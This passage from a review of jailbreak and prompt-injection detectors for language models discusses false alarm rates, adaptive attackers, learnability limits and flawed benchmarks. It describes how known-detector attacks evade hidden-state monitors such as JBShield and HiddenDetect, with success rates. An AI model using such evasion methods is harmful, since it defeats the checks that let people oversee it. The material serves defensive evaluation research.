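The rate for emails is more than 40 times the rate for Dolly. Other collections in the training data hide prompt injections in emails, so the classifier may have learned to associate the email format with attacks. Zhang and colleagues and Tehabsim and colleagues both set thresholds on Dolly, which was the easiest of the five. A threshold set on Dolly could therefore be far too low for a service that handles people's email.

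Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four differently worded instructions for spotting hidden injections. The version that caught the most injections (93%) also flagged 91% of harmless emails in one collection.

Few studies measure false alarm rates for rare languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) notes that most earlier research focuses on English, and *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) adds that researchers seldom treat other languages as a separate security problem. Studies of other languages often count missed attacks. *SEALGuard* (2025) compared plain harmful requests in English with jailbreaks in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Existing filters were less effective on the jailbreaks, but the comparison changes both the technique and the language,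 so it can't isolate the effect of either.

A good score on attacks in a rare language can also be misleading. If a test's harmful prompts are in Zulu and its harmless ones are in English, a detector can score well by flagging everything in Zulu. It would also flag a bookshop customer who asks in Zulu about opening hours. A test can reveal this flaw only if it includes harmless prompts in the same language as the attacks.

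### Attackers who know the detector

Most of the tests so far used attacks that took no account of the detector. Zhang and colleagues also tested MTK and four earlier detectors against an attacker who knew the detector. They set each threshold to give an FPR of 5%, and then used 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts. The table gives the TPR and the share of attacks that both worked on the model and passed the detector:

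| Detector | Llama 2: TPR | Llama 2: worked and passed | Vicuna: TPR | Vicuna: worked and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

HiddenDetect had caught 83% of the ordinary GCG attacks, so its earlier score did not predict this failure. On Vicuna, all four earlier detectors missed every attack, while MTK still caught 85%. Across 27 variations of the attack on MTK with Llama 2, at most 19% of attempts both jailbroke the model and evaded detection.

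This is good evidence that MTK is harder to evade than the other four, but the same researchers designed both MTK and the attacks on it. They acknowledge that someone may find a stronger attack. Even with a 13% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that JBShield, an earlier detector that reads hidden states, also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV).

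RTV starts with a "refusal direction" at each of three layers, which is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. It measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with this direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Doing this for the last five tokens at all three layers gives 15 numbers. RTV then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to the averages for harmless and plainly harmful prompts, and uses the smaller distance as its score:

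M = min(D(harmless), D(harmful)).

RTV was calibrated on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks. A high score means that a prompt resembles neither group. RTV treats plainly harmful requests as familiar, so the model itself has to refuse them.

The attack that defeated JBShield makes a prompt look neither harmless nor harmful at the first of the three layers that RTV reads, and closer to harmful at the last. RTV caught all 164 examples of this attack at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at 1%. It also caught every example of five other attacks, but only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of those from PAIR, which writes fluent jailbreaks. An attacker who knew every detail of RTV succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

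Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama 3 8B. Their harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the ones they used to set the threshold, so the false positive rate of 5% may not hold for real users. They tested only attackers who change the words of a prompt, and left open whether other kinds of attacker could do better.

### When anomalies can be learned at all

Some of these difficulties may have no complete solution. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) studied methods that train only on normal examples and must then recognise abnormal ones. Roughly, the task is learnable if a method's error approaches the lowest possible for its kind of detector as the number of normal examples grows, whatever the abnormal examples are. They proved that in several settings, no method can do this.

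Overlap between normal and abnormal examples is one source of the difficulty. Suppose that 10% of benign messages to the bookshop are emotional pleas and none are in Morse code. In a test where half of the messages are attacks, the error rates depend on what the attackers do:

| | Detector flags pleas and Morse code | Detector flags only Morse code |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers write pleas | 5% | 50% |
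| All attackers use Morse code | 5% | 0% |

The best detector differs between the two rows, but the benign training messages are the same. A method that trains only on those messages can't identify the best one, and collecting more such messages won't help.

The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), notes that some of the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which learning is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learnability from non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that, broadly, lets the amount of data needed vary from one problem to another. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker standard.

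MTK and Learning to Detect also use plainly harmful requests, which give some information about what attacks may look like, so the impossibility results for methods that train only on normal data don't apply to them directly. Those results do suggest why a detector that uses only benign prompts has such difficulty with an emotional plea.

### Why detection may be as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting tampered inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection seems easier. The theorem concerns attackers who make a limited change to an input so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. A detector is robust if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every changed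 version.

To see how the proof works, suppose that a detector for short texts is robust to changes of up to four letters. It can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust to changes of up to two letters:

1. Run the detector on the changed text. If it accepts the text, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the text, search every text within two letters of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that text.

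The search always succeeds, because the original is within two letters and the detector accepts it. Any text the search finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 letters from the original, so the detector's answer must be right. In general, a detector robust at distance ε gives a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Tramèr also proved a similar result in the other direction.

The search could take impossibly long, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier. But the search needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. An extraordinary claim about detection therefore deserves as much doubt as the matching claim about classification. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Later tests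 broke many of these detectors.

The theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs and a limit on how far an attacker can move an input. Jailbreaks fit these conditions poorly because an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt, and researchers have no agreed measure of how far a paraphrase is from the original. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about claims that jailbreak detectors are robust, but it doesn't prove that they must fail.

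### Tests that give away the answer

A detector can also score well by learning features of the test data that are unrelated to attacks. Many collections contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a detector can label a prompt correctly by recognising which collection it came from. Fomin found that a classifier could identify which of the 18 collections a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using hidden states, and with almost 97% accuracy using a more detailed representation of the same activity.

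Ordinary testing hides this because it puts prompts from the same collection in both the training and test sets. Fomin's detector had an AUROC of 0.996 when he tested it this way, and 0.912 when he held out whole collections for testing. On two small Qwen models, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. He tried seven ways to close the gap, and all fell well short.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) uses a random split of this kind, with every type of attack in both the training and test sets. Its classifiers predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed with over 80% accuracy, but the paper claims this only for known types of attack. Learning to Detect has a related weakness. Liang and colleagues took their safe training prompts from a collection of questions about pictures and their harmful ones from AdvBench, so the classifiers could learn differences in style as well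 as safety. But they generated all the images with the same program, which removes one possible giveaway.

When test prompts share a template, the test can cover far fewer distinct cases than its size suggests. All the SAA prompts published with MTK contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the text added to the end. When Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 prompts with different requests, MTK's TPR on Llama 2 was almost the same (11.2%), so this particular result held up.

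Jailbreaks can also be recognized by their length. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), the average jailbreak had 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as many as an ordinary prompt. A detector that reacted to length would do fairly well on that collection, but would also flag a bookshop customer who pasted in a chapter for discussion. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests the effect of length by dividing attack prompts into three groups, from short to long, and comparing calibration error, the gap between a filter's confidence and its accuracy. It describes the results as similar across the groups, but the third version of LlamaGuard had an error of 50% on the shortest prompts and 33% on the longest, so length may still have had some effect.

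Researchers can also favour their own detector when they choose its settings. If they choose its threshold on the test data, its results may be worse on new prompts than the reported rates. A subtler problem arises when they tune their own detector more than its rivals. Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's threshold on validation data from their own collections, but left one rival, which compares the answers to altered copies of a prompt, at its published default. Some of SALLIE's lead over that method may come from this difference in tuning.

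Random choices can have a similar effect. MTK's published code includes a random seed for each model, which determines the reference prompts and other details. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these seeds with others in 50 runs per model. The published seeds gave the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how Zhang and colleagues chose the seeds, but anyone using a different seed should expect a somewhat lower score. On Mistral, MTK's TPR against one kind of attack, SAA, ranged from 0% to 100% across the runs.

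### What a convincing evaluation would report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the FPR on traffic like the service's own, and reporting the TPR for each type of attack at a low FPR such as 1%. A service where attacks are very rare would need an even lower FPR, which takes many benign prompts to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, because a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of raising none on that many prompts (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Tehabsim and colleagues used 500 prompts from each collection of real conversations, so an FPR of 0.1% would produce an average of half a false alarm per collection.

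A convincing evaluation would also include:

- separate false positive rates for pseudo-malicious prompts, code, emails, several languages and messages from people in distress
- attacks from collections that played no part in training or tuning, with many different requests for each technique
- tests by outsiders who know the detector, with the number of attempts and the share that both pass the detector and get a harmful answer
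- human checks of those answers, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that only 3 of 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful met a stricter standard of usable harm
- results for a plain linear classifier and for prompt length alone, with every threshold set on the same data
- the range of results over several random seeds, and a repeat some months later, because detectors become less accurate as attacks change.
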